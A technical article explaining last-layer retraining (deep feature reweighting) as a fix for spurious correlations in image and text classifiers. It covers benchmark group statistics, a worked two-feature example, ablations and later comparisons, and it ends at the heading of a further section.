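# Last-layer retraining on small group-balanced sets as a remedy for spurious correlations

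## Spurious correlations, groups and the benchmarks

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a statistical link between a label and a property of the input that does not determine the label. Photographs of waterbirds usually show water, so a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) can do well by recognising water, but it will then misclassify a duck on a lawn. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite an earlier finding that networks trained to recognise pneumonia relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays. Last-layer retraining is one of the less computationally demanding remedies. It refits only the final linear layer of the trained network, using data that the network has not trained on.

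### How a classifier comes to rely on the background

The standard test case, Waterbirds, is artificial. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of the photographs in CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species, and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

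In Waterbirds, the background is the spurious attribute, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The bird's appearance is the core feature, which does determine the label. A group consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. The background matches the type of bird in the two majority groups but not in the two minority groups, which together hold 240 of the 4,795 training images.

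Ordinary training gives a network little reason to look past the background. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

where $\ell$ measures how badly the model does on input $x_i$ with label $y_i$. Every image counts the same, so the 56 waterbirds on land carry 1.2% of the weight. A model that ignored the bird altogether could still reach 95% accuracy on data with the training set's mix, as Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, point out.

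Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, give the accuracy of an ERM network group by group: 99.3% for landbirds on land, 96.3% for waterbirds on water, 73.3% for landbirds on water and 72.6% for waterbirds on land. The average is 97.3%, and the failure on waterbirds on land costs that average only a third of a point. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy (WGA) as well, the lowest test accuracy over all groups:

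$$\text{WGA} = \min_{g}\; \Pr(\hat y(x) = y \mid \text{group } g).$$

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) measured the effect of the background more directly by replacing the scenery behind the same bird. This changed an ERM network's prediction on 13.1% of test images. The network therefore uses the background, but not exclusively, since a network that used only the background would get every minority image wrong.

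The ERM baseline also varies considerably with the training recipe. Sagawa and colleagues measured a WGA of 60.0% on Waterbirds with default settings and 6.7% after a single pass through the data, while *Peel, Don't Whack* reports 74.1%. A large gain over ERM may therefore be partly due to a weak baseline. Making the model bigger does not clearly improve worst-group performance. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), average error fell as ERM models grew, but worst-group error stayed near 44% on Waterbirds and above 50% on a dataset of faces.

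### The last layer is a logistic regression

A classification network splits into two parts. The feature extractor $e_\psi$, which is every layer before the last, turns an input $x$ into a vector $e_\psi(x)$, the embedding. For ResNet-50, the image network in most Waterbirds experiments, that vector has 2,048 entries. The last layer then gives each class $k$ a score, or logit, which is a weighted sum of those entries plus a constant, and converts the scores into probabilities:

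$$p(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(w_k^\top e_\psi(x) + b_k\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(w_j^\top e_\psi(x) + b_j\big)}.$$

With two classes only the difference between the scores matters. Writing $w = w_1 - w_0$ and $b = b_1 - b_0$, the formula becomes

$$p(\text{waterbird} \mid x) = \sigma\!\big(w^\top e_\psi(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

which is exactly logistic regression, with the embedding in the place of the usual measured variables. The training loss is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$. Once $\psi$ is fixed, this loss is convex in $w$ and $b$, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, and there are only about two thousand numbers to find. Qiu and colleagues put the time at under a minute on standard hardware if the embeddings are already in storage.

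Suppose one direction in the embedding tracks water and another tracks the shape of the bill. A new $w$ can put less weight on the first and more on the second without changing the extractor, but it can't use the bill's shape if the extractor never encoded it.

### The four standard datasets

Most of the literature uses Waterbirds and three other datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities labeled blond or not blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. In MultiNLI the task is to classify whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain a negation word (*nobody*, *no*, *never*, *nothing*), so negation is the spurious attribute. In CivilComments the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and the spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity such as a gender, race or religion. The usual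 network for the two text datasets is BERT, a pretrained language model.

The group sizes below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023), with one correction. The paper lists 2,225 test images for each landbird group, but the number must be 2,255 for the groups to add up to the test set's 5,794 images.

| Dataset | Label | Spurious attribute | Training | Share of training | Validation | Test |
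|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | landbird | land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 467 | 2,255 |
| | landbird | water | 184 | 3.8% | 466 | 2,255 |
| | waterbird | land | 56 | 1.2% | 133 | 642 |
| | waterbird | water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | non-blond | female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| | non-blond | male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| | blond | female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
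| | blond | male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 182 | 180 |
| CivilComments | non-toxic | no identity | 148,186 | 55.1% | 25,159 | 74,780 |
| | non-toxic | identity | 90,337 | 33.6% | 14,966 | 43,778 |
| | toxic | no identity | 12,731 | 4.7% | 2,111 | 6,455 |
| | toxic | identity | 17,784 | 6.6% | 2,944 | 8,769 |
| MultiNLI | contradiction | no negation | 57,498 | 27.9% | 22,814 | 34,597 |
| | contradiction | negation | 11,158 | 5.4% | 4,634 | 6,655 |
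| | entailment | no negation | 67,376 | 32.7% | 26,949 | 40,496 |
| | entailment | negation | 1,521 | 0.7% | 613 | 886 |
| | neither | no negation | 66,630 | 32.3% | 26,655 | 39,930 |
| | neither | negation | 1,992 | 1.0% | 797 | 1,148 |

(Kirichenko and colleagues give the same four training sizes for Waterbirds but list the groups in the opposite order, so that a reader would take waterbirds on water for the largest group.)

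Only Waterbirds has two large groups and two small ones. The correlation in CelebA is lopsided, because about 94% of blond people are women but most women are not blond. Liu and colleagues count non-blond women as a minority group because they break this correlation, although they are the largest group. Blond men are the hard cases, and the test set has just 180 of them. When they are the worst group, one photograph changes the WGA by more than half a percentage point.

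CivilComments is barely a spurious-correlation problem. Of the comments that mention an identity, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest. The larger imbalance is between toxic and non-toxic labels. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the labels alone does about as well on this dataset as a method that uses full group information.

### Three traps in reading the scores

Unlike the Waterbirds training set, the validation and test sets have each class split evenly between land and water backgrounds. Sagawa and colleagues split them this way because the rare groups would otherwise be too small to measure. The validation set is a quarter of the size of the training set, yet it has more than twice as many waterbirds on land (133 against 56). Any method that fits parameters on the validation data therefore gets balanced backgrounds without having to rebalance them. CelebA doesn't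 offer this advantage, since blond men are rare in its validation set too, at 0.9%. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a validation set in practice would probably be skewed.

Researchers conventionally compute average accuracy on Waterbirds by weighting the accuracy on each test group by that group's share of the training set. The ERM network of Liu and colleagues scores 97.3% this way, but would score about 86% if every test image counted equally.

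Some Waterbirds labels are wrong. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), a study of fine-grained image recognition, puts the error rate of the species labels in CUB at about 4%. Many of those errors presumably confuse one sparrow with another and don't affect the landbird label. But an error that confuses a landbird with a waterbird carries over into Waterbirds, where a correct prediction is then counted as wrong. LaBonte and colleagues knowingly keep the uncorrected labels so that their scores stay comparable with earlier work, as do Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. That is reasonable, but it makes small differences between high scores hard to interpret.

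CivilComments exists in two versions. The table above uses the one that merges all identities into one attribute, which gives four groups. Liu and colleagues instead score 16 overlapping groups, a toxic and a non-toxic one for each of eight identities, so a comment that mentions both women and Muslims belongs to more than one group. Taking the minimum accuracy over more and narrower groups tends to lower the WGA. For group DRO, a method described below, Liu and colleagues report a WGA of 69.9% on 16 groups, while LaBonte and colleagues list 80.4% on four. Both models were trained on the four merged groups, so most of the gap probably comes from the scoring.

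### Earlier remedies

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, replaces the average in ERM with a maximum. Sagawa and colleagues minimize the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta),$$

where $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss over the training examples in group $g$ alone. Their algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it while the group's loss is high, and scales each training step by it.

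Group DRO achieved little on its own. A large network can fit every training example, which brings the worst group's training loss as close to zero as the average. On CelebA, ERM and group DRO both had a WGA of 41.1%. Group DRO began to work when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either by heavily penalizing large weights or by ending training early. The tuned versions reached a WGA of 91.4% on Waterbirds, 88.9% on CelebA and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Group DRO requires a group label for every training example (162,770 on CelebA), identifying the group the example belongs to.

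Liu and colleagues' Just Train Twice (JTT) avoids that burden. It trains an ERM network for a limited time, collects the training examples that this network misclassifies, and trains a second network with those examples weighted more heavily (100 times on Waterbirds). The errors are a rough guide to the minority groups. For example, waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training data but 19.1% of the error set. JTT reached a WGA of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA.

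JTT still needs group labels on the validation set to choose its settings. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy instead, its scores dropped to 62.5% and 40.6%, below their ERM baseline. *Peel, Don't Whack*, which did not search over settings, reports only 49.8% for JTT on CelebA.

The crudest remedy is to discard data until the groups are the same size. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that subsampling or reweighting classes and groups matched more elaborate methods, trained faster and added no hyperparameters. They also concluded that group labels matter most for model selection, which is consistent with the problem with JTT. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) proves, for a simplified two-group model, that subsampling the majority group improves performance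 on the minority group.

But fully balancing Waterbirds by discarding data leaves four groups of 56, or 224 of its 4,795 images, to train the whole network. Weighting the groups equally keeps every image, but it is not reliable either. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, it raised WGA to 88.0% on Waterbirds but gave slightly lower WGA than ERM on MultiNLI.

### Two forerunners that refit the classifier

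The idea of balancing only the classifier came from long-tailed recognition, where a few classes have many examples and most have few. In *Decoupling Representation and Classifier for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Kang and colleagues (2019) first trained the whole network on the data without rebalancing it. They then froze the feature extractor, re-initialized the classifier and retrained it with class-balanced sampling. This sampling draws each example in class $y$ with probability $1/(K n_y)$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $n_y$ is the number of examples in class $y$, so every class appears equally often (*Decoupled Training for Long-Tailed Classification With Stochastic Representations*, 2023).

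Surprisingly, ordinary, unbalanced sampling in the first stage produced the best representation, and adjusting the classifier alone brought a large improvement, according to the survey *Deep Long-Tailed Learning* (2021). *A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) still uses the two stages but changes the loss in both.

Menon, Rawat and Kumar extended the approach from classes to subgroups in *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* (2020). They asked whether the bias of an ERM network is in its representation or its classification layer, and tried two corrections that leave the representation unchanged. One froze the embeddings and retrained the classifier after subsampling the dominant subgroups. The other kept the classifier but set a separate decision threshold for each value of the attribute, which requires knowing the attribute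 of every new input. Both were competitive with methods that change the training of the whole network, and after correction larger models could do better on the worst subgroup.

Menon and colleagues refitted the classifier on a subset of the training data used to learn the embeddings. Two years later, deep feature reweighting used held-out data for this step.

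## The view that the fault lies in the last layer

A network that fails on minority groups may never have learned the core feature, or it may have learned it and given it too little weight. Much of the work before 2022 attributed the failure to the features and changed how the whole network trains. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces both core and spurious features, which the last layer then combines badly. They place the issue in the weights assigned to those features, "not in the features extracted by the models."

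Kirichenko and colleagues found that a linear classifier could often recover the core feature from a network's embeddings, even when the network's WGA on artificial images was 0%. The rest of their evidence comes from retraining: if a new last layer on unchanged embeddings corrects most of the errors on minority groups, the embeddings must already contain the information needed to classify those groups. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that ERM features are good enough to match the best methods on the standard benchmarks, without claiming that these features are ideal. They expect better representation learning to improve the results further.

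They also found that on Waterbirds, the logit for an image is close to the sum of the logit for the bird on a plain background and the logit for the background alone. The last layer thus roughly adds a contribution from the bird to one from the background. A model with just two features has the same structure and can be solved by hand.

### A worked example with two features

Let the label $y$ and the spurious attribute $a$ each be $+1$ or $-1$. Both labels are equally common, and $a$ agrees with $y$ in 95% of examples. The embedding has two entries, a core feature $z_c$ and a spurious feature $z_s$:

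$$z_c = y + \varepsilon_c, \quad \varepsilon_c \sim N(0,\,1), \qquad\qquad z_s = a + \varepsilon_s, \quad \varepsilon_s \sim N(0,\,0.09).$$

The core feature is a noisy measurement of the label, whereas the spurious feature measures the spurious attribute with little noise (a standard deviation of only 0.3).

Logistic regression has no closed-form solution on these data, so the example uses a linear discriminant, another standard linear classifier. When the features are uncorrelated within each class, as here, the discriminant gives each feature a weight equal to half the distance between the two class means, divided by the variance within a class:

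$$w_j = \frac{\tfrac12\big(E[z_j \mid y=1] - E[z_j \mid y=-1]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(z_j \mid y)}.$$

For the core feature the class means are $1$ and $-1$ and the variance is 1, so $w_c = 1$. For the spurious feature the mean in the class $y=1$ is $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.9$. Its variance within the class has two parts: 0.09 from the noise, and $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$ because $a$ has the opposite sign in one example out of twenty. The weight is therefore

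$$w_s = \frac{0.9}{0.09 + 0.19} \approx 3.21.$$

The classifier predicts the sign of the score $z_c + 3.21\,z_s$, whose noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 + 3.21^2 \times 0.09} \approx 1.39$. In the majority group with $y = a = 1$, the score averages $1 + 3.21 = 4.21$, which is 3.03 standard deviations above zero, so 99.9% of predictions are correct. In the minority group with $y = 1$ and $a = -1$, the score averages $1 - 3.21 = -2.21$, which is 1.59 standard deviations below zero, so only 5.6% of predictions are correct. By symmetry, the two groups with $y = -1$ have the same accuracies. Average accuracy is $0.95 \times 99.9\% + 0.05 \times 5.6\% \approx 95.2\%$. The spurious feature alone would give 95.0%, so the core feature adds only about 0.2 percentage points to the average.

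When the weights are refit on group-balanced data, in which $a$ is $+1$ and $-1$ equally often within each class, the spurious feature averages zero in both classes. The numerator of $w_s$ is then zero, so $w_s$ is zero, while the core feature keeps its weight of 1. A prediction is correct whenever the noise in $z_c$ does not flip its sign, which has probability $\Phi(1) = 84.1\%$ in every group, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With enough balanced data, logistic regression would also drop the spurious feature.

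WGA has risen from 5.6% to 84.1% although the features are unchanged. But on data with the original 95:5 mix, average accuracy has fallen from 95.2% to 84.1%, so the classifier makes more than three times as many errors. The accuracy falls because the refitted classifier ignores $a$, not because the fit is defective. As long as $a$ agrees with $y$ 95% of the time, it is useful evidence about $y$.

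The middle row of the table below adds a compromise, with equal weights on the two features.

| Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | Majority groups | Minority groups | Average at 95:5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3.21 | 99.9% | 5.6% | 95.2% |
| 1 | 1 | 97.2% | 50.0% | 94.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

Cutting the spurious weight from 3.21 to 1 lowers average accuracy by 0.3 points and raises minority accuracy from 5.6% to 50%. A training procedure that optimizes only average accuracy is therefore unlikely to make this change. Cutting the weight further, from 1 to 0, lowers average accuracy by almost 11 points.

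### The procedure step by step

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) does the same with real embeddings. In Kirichenko and colleagues' general description, it discards the last layer and trains a new one on data in which groups are equally represented. The version behind their main results takes this data from the validation set and works as follows.

1. Train the network with ERM on the whole training set, without reweighting groups or classes. The image networks start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They train for 100 passes over the data on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA. BERT trains for five passes on the text datasets. There is no early stopping.

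2. Run the held-out examples through the network once and save the embeddings. Then standardize each entry $j$ by subtracting its mean $m_j$ and dividing by its standard deviation $s_j$, so that $\tilde e_j = (e_j - m_j)/s_j$. Both statistics come from the reweighting set.

3. Keep every example of the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. The smallest validation group has 133 images on Waterbirds and 182 on CelebA, which gives reweighting sets of 532 and 728 images. On MultiNLI, six groups of 613 give 3,678 sentence pairs. The groups in CivilComments overlap, so each comment counts toward the smallest group that contains it.

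4. Fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which charges for the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With two classes and labels coded as $\pm1$, the fit minimizes
$$\lVert w \rVert_1 + C \sum_{i} \log\!\Big(1 + \exp\!\big(-y_i\,(w^\top \tilde e_i + b)\big)\Big).$$
A smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. An L1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so the new layer ignores much of the embedding.

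5. Choose $C$ from seven values between 0.01 and 1. To do this, split the validation set in half, fit on one half with each value, and keep the value with the highest WGA on the other half. Then refit on the full validation set with that $C$.

6. Repeat the final fit on 10 different random balanced subsamples and average the 10 sets of weights.

Averaging the weights does not turn the classifier into a committee of 10 models that all have to run at test time. The logit is linear in the weights, so the average of 10 logits for the same standardized embedding equals a single logit with averaged weights:

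$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{m=1}^{10}\big(w_m^\top \tilde e + b_m\big) = \bar w^\top \tilde e + \bar b.$$

The result is one linear layer of the same size as the one it replaces. The repeated draws matter most when the groups differ greatly in size. On CelebA, each subsample contains the same 182 blond men but only 182 of the 8,535 non-blond women in the validation set. Ten independent draws cover about a fifth of those women.

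The tuning step relies on few examples from the smallest group. Half of CelebA's validation set has about 91 blond men, so one photograph can change the WGA used to choose $C$ by more than a point. But $C$ is the only setting to tune, which leaves less room for a bad choice than in methods with several. Trying another value of $C$ takes only another logistic regression, while group DRO requires retraining the whole network for each combination of settings.

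Kirichenko and colleagues also answer the objection that DFR needs group labels. Virtually all competing methods, even those that train without group labels, use group-labeled validation data to choose their settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such data should use it to fit a better model as well as to tune one.

Standardization (step 2) matters because the penalty depends on units. A feature with values ten times as large needs a weight only a tenth as large to have the same effect, so its penalty is smaller. Standardizing puts the entries of the embedding on one scale but leaves the correlations between them. If many entries vary together, their shared direction still has a large variance and therefore a smaller penalty. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) derives this for the more common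 L2 penalty, $\tau\lVert w\rVert_2^2$. The penalty on a direction with variance $\lambda_j$ is $\tau v_j^2/\lambda_j$, where $v_j$ is the direction's weight after rescaling to unit variance. High-variance directions are therefore penalized less, which does harm if they carry the spurious feature. Whitening, a transformation that also removes the correlations, eliminates this difference.

Holstege and colleagues found that whitening the embeddings before DFR, rather than standardizing them, raised WGA on Waterbirds but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. The Waterbirds result may not carry over to the usual setup, because the validation set they list has the same skewed group proportions as the training set. It has 13 waterbirds on land instead of the usual 133, so a group-balanced subsample contains only 52 images.

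### Results on the four benchmarks

The table gives WGA in percent, as Kirichenko and colleagues report it. The only new method is Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which uses the validation set's group labels to infer group labels for the training set, then trains on those. The CivilComments scores use the 16 overlapping groups.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
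|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | none | 74.9 | 46.9 | 65.9 | 55.6 |
| JTT | validation (tuning only) | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Subsampling | training and validation | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | – |
| SSA | validation (training and tuning) | 89.0 | 89.8 | 76.6 | 69.9 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| DFR | validation (fitting and tuning) | 92.9 | 88.3 | 74.7 | 70.1 |

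Retraining the last layer raises WGA over ERM by 18.0 points on Waterbirds, 41.4 on CelebA, 8.8 on MultiNLI and 14.5 on CivilComments. The DFR scores are averages over five runs, with standard deviations between 0.2 and 1.1 points, so none of these gains is due to chance in a single run.

Kirichenko and colleagues call DFR competitive with group DRO "across the board", which is fair for three of the four datasets. DFR leads by 1.5 points on Waterbirds. Group DRO leads by 0.6 points on CelebA and DFR by 0.2 on CivilComments, but both differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On MultiNLI, group DRO leads by 3.0 points, about four times the standard deviation of DFR's score. DFR also uses far fewer group labels. On CelebA, it uses the 19,867 validation labels, while group DRO also uses 162,770 training labels.

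Group DRO and JTT use the validation set only to choose settings, whereas DFR fits parameters to it. On Waterbirds, DFR therefore trains on 133 waterbirds on land that the other two methods never train on. SSA is a fairer comparison because it also trains on the validation set and uses the same labels. DFR is ahead of SSA by 3.9 points on Waterbirds and level on CivilComments, but behind by 1.5 points on CelebA and 1.9 on MultiNLI. Retraining only the last layer therefore does about as well as retraining the whole network with the same information, and takes a fraction of the computation.

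Average accuracy falls, as in the worked example. The next table gives the mean accuracy, in percent, of every method except subsampling, with groups weighted by their share of the training data.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 98.1 | 95.3 | 82.8 | 92.1 |
| JTT | 93.3 | 88.0 | 78.6 | 91.1 |
| SSA | 92.2 | 92.8 | 79.9 | 88.2 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 92.9 | 81.4 | 88.9 |
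| DFR | 94.2 | 91.3 | 82.1 | 87.2 |

DFR's mean accuracy is lower than ERM's by 3.9 points on Waterbirds, 4.0 on CelebA, 0.7 on MultiNLI and 4.9 on CivilComments. (For CelebA, another table in the same paper gives a mean of 89.6% at the same WGA, which would make the loss 5.7 points.) These losses are small next to the gains in WGA, but ERM made few errors to begin with, so the relative increase in errors can be large. The error rate triples on Waterbirds, from 1.9% to 5.8%, and nearly doubles on CelebA, from 4.7% to 8.7%. On new data with the same mix of groups as the training data, DFR would therefore do better on the worst group but make more mistakes overall.

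The loss is still much smaller than the 11 points in the example, because real core features are more informative than the one assumed there. A bird's appearance identifies its type far more than 84% of the time, so a classifier loses less accuracy by ignoring the background. Group DRO has a similar loss. Its mean accuracy is lower than DFR's on Waterbirds and MultiNLI and higher on the other two datasets.

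### Which parts of the recipe matter

Ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method at a time, show that the details of DFR's regression matter a good deal, even though DFR is often described as just a logistic regression on balanced data.

Without the L1 penalty, WGA falls from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA, probably because there are too few examples relative to features. The Waterbirds reweighting set has only 532 images, while the embedding has 2,048 features. With more features than examples, a linear classifier can usually fit the labels perfectly in infinitely many ways, many of which rely on accidental patterns in those images. The worked example assumed unlimited data, so balance alone drove the spurious weight to zero. With a few hundred images, balance still removes the correlation between background and label, but the classifier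 also needs a penalty to keep it from memorizing noise.

Averaging several fits helps for a related reason. On CelebA, a single fit reaches about 85% WGA, and the average of three reaches 88.6%. Further fits add little, so the 10 in the standard recipe are more than enough.

Dropping either safeguard alone seems to lower WGA on CelebA by only a few points, but dropping both lowers it much more. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) ran a simplified DFR with one subsample and no L1 penalty, on balanced sets of the usual 532 and 728 images. WGA was 89.7% on Waterbirds but only 62.8% on CelebA. Their ERM network for CelebA was about as good as the one in the 2022 experiments (44.6% against 46.9%), so a weak starting point does not explain the 25-point gap. The penalty and the averaging probably compensate for each other, because both reduce the influence of the particular 728 faces in a subsample.

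This casts some doubt on the 2022 conclusion by Kirichenko and colleagues that subsampling is essential. They compared it with balanced sampling, which keeps all the validation data but draws from each group equally often during training. Balanced sampling reached 89.2% on Waterbirds but only 67.7% on CelebA. Memorization is a plausible cause of the low CelebA score, since each blond man has to appear about 47 times as often as each non-blond woman for the two groups to appear equally often. But the balanced-sampling runs also used a different optimizer and lacked DFR's penalty and averaging. Luo and colleagues subsampled without the penalty or averaging and got a similarly poor score, so the lack of these two may account for much of the difference.

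The settings used to train the original network matter less than one might expect. Kirichenko and colleagues varied the learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), batch size and data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images). The table shows the worst-group accuracy (WGA) on Waterbirds for each of the eight configurations.

| Learning rate | Weight decay | Batch size | Augmentation | ERM | DFR |
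|---:|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 32 | yes | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 32 | no | 73.4% | 90.9% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 32 | yes | 24.1% | 88.0% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 32 | no | 66.4% | 90.1% |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 32 | yes | 71.5% | 91.9% |
| 0.003 | 0.001 | 32 | no | 76.5% | 89.5% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 64 | yes | 73.5% | 93.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 64 | no | 69.5% | 89.0% |

The ERM scores range over 52 points, while the DFR scores range over only five. The most striking change is in the third row, where worst-group accuracy rises from 24.1% to 88.0%. These results strongly support the central claim, because replacing the last layer removes most of the difference between the networks. On CelebA, four configurations had ERM scores between 40.6% and 46.9% and DFR scores between 85.6% and 88.3%.

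The remaining five points come from the features. That range is more than three times DFR's lead over group DRO on Waterbirds, and group DRO would have come out ahead with some of these settings. The network with the best ERM score (76.5%) has one of the lower DFR scores, so the WGA of the original classifier is a poor guide to which features to keep. Augmentation helps in three of the four pairs, by 2.0 to 4.1 points.

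If refitting one layer works, refitting more layers might work better. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by re-initializing different parts of the network and training them on the balanced validation data.

| Part retrained | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA |
|---|---:|---:|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last residual block | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| All layers | 35.6% | 77.8% |

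Retraining the last two layers makes little difference, and retraining more than that hurts. The bottom row is not a fair test of changing the features, because it trains a large network from random weights on a few hundred images. A more informative comparison starts from the ImageNet weights and fine-tunes the whole network on the balanced validation data, without using the training set. This gives a WGA of 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA, only about four points below DFR. A pretrained network and a few hundred balanced images are therefore enough to get much of DFR's advantage over ERM, and the ERM stage on the full training set adds the remaining four points or so.

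These experiments show that the last layer is the best part to retrain when balanced data are scarce. None of them had enough balanced data to learn better features, so whether better features would also help remains open.

### DFR in comparisons from 2026

Four years later DFR is a standard baseline, and its rank depends heavily on whether researchers copied its scores or ran it again.

Several papers reprint these scores in their tables. *SAGE* takes its Waterbirds and CelebA baselines from the original papers, so it lists DFR at the same 92.9% and 88.3%. In that table, DFR ranks first on Waterbirds and third on CelebA, behind group DRO (88.9%) and Correct-n-Contrast (88.8%), a method that trains the features to be similar within a class regardless of the spurious attribute. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) reprints the same two scores as a reference point for a method that changes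 no parameters.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, also use published figures for these datasets, but their figures for DFR are 92.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA. DFR is again third on CelebA. On Waterbirds it is second to ExMap, which infers groups from heatmaps of the image regions a network relies on and scores 92.5%. DFR would have been first with the 2022 figure. The copied Waterbirds scores for group DRO also vary, from 89.9% in *SAGE* to 90.7% in Garg and colleagues and 91.4% in the 2022 paper. That spread is as large as DFR's original lead, so a difference of about a point between copied scores means very little.

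Garg and colleagues ran DFR themselves on UMNIST, where the task is to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 and the digit 8 is rare in training. DFR had the highest WGA at 97.1%, just ahead of group DRO at 96.8%. ERM already reached 93.9%, so no method could improve on it by much.

*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) compares DFR with three later last-layer methods on CelebA. DFR scores 87.5%, close to the original result, and the others score 85.7%, 82.6% and 80.7%. The 1.8-point gap between DFR and the closest competitor is within the variation between runs. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) finds that DFR raises WGA more than fine-tuning the whole network with group DRO does. But this is little evidence of how DFR compares with group DRO at its best, because group DRO reached only 73.8% on Waterbirds and 47.0%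 on CelebA in those experiments, far below the 91.4% and 88.9% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained with their tuned version.

The broadest comparison under one setup comes from Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*. They trained nine methods on six image datasets, using a smaller network, ResNet-18, without pretraining. They also added the balanced data to the training sets of the methods that do not otherwise use them, which removes the advantage DFR had in 2022. Their score is the accuracy on minority groups and not the WGA, so the numbers are not comparable with those above. (ERM gets 90.8% on CelebA by this measure.)

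| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR | Best method | Rank of DFR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebA | 90.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 2 of 9 |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 89.7% | 2 of 9 |
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% | 4 of 9 |
| Spuco-Animals | 39.8% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 67.1% | 4 of 9 |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% | 5 of 9 |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 98.8% | 6 of 9 |

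DFR beats ERM on every dataset, but group DRO beats DFR on four of the six. On Waterbirds, DFR drops from first place to fifth. Two changes could explain this. The other methods now also train on the balanced data, and the network is not pretrained. Without pretraining, the network must learn what a bird looks like from only 4,795 Waterbirds images and the small balanced set, so its features are probably much weaker. The paper's own method, which also retrains the step that pools features across the image, beats DFR on every dataset.

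*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares methods under even harder conditions. Training and validation data were severely limited, and the spurious correlation was extremely strong and also present in the validation set. Methods based on explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than DFR and group DRO. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered versions of the training images to break the correlation. The validation set had so few minority examples that choosing settings became unreliable for all methods. DFR is especially vulnerable to this shortage because the size of the smallest validation group also determines how much data it can use to train its new last layer.

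## The view that group labels can be replaced by the model's own errors

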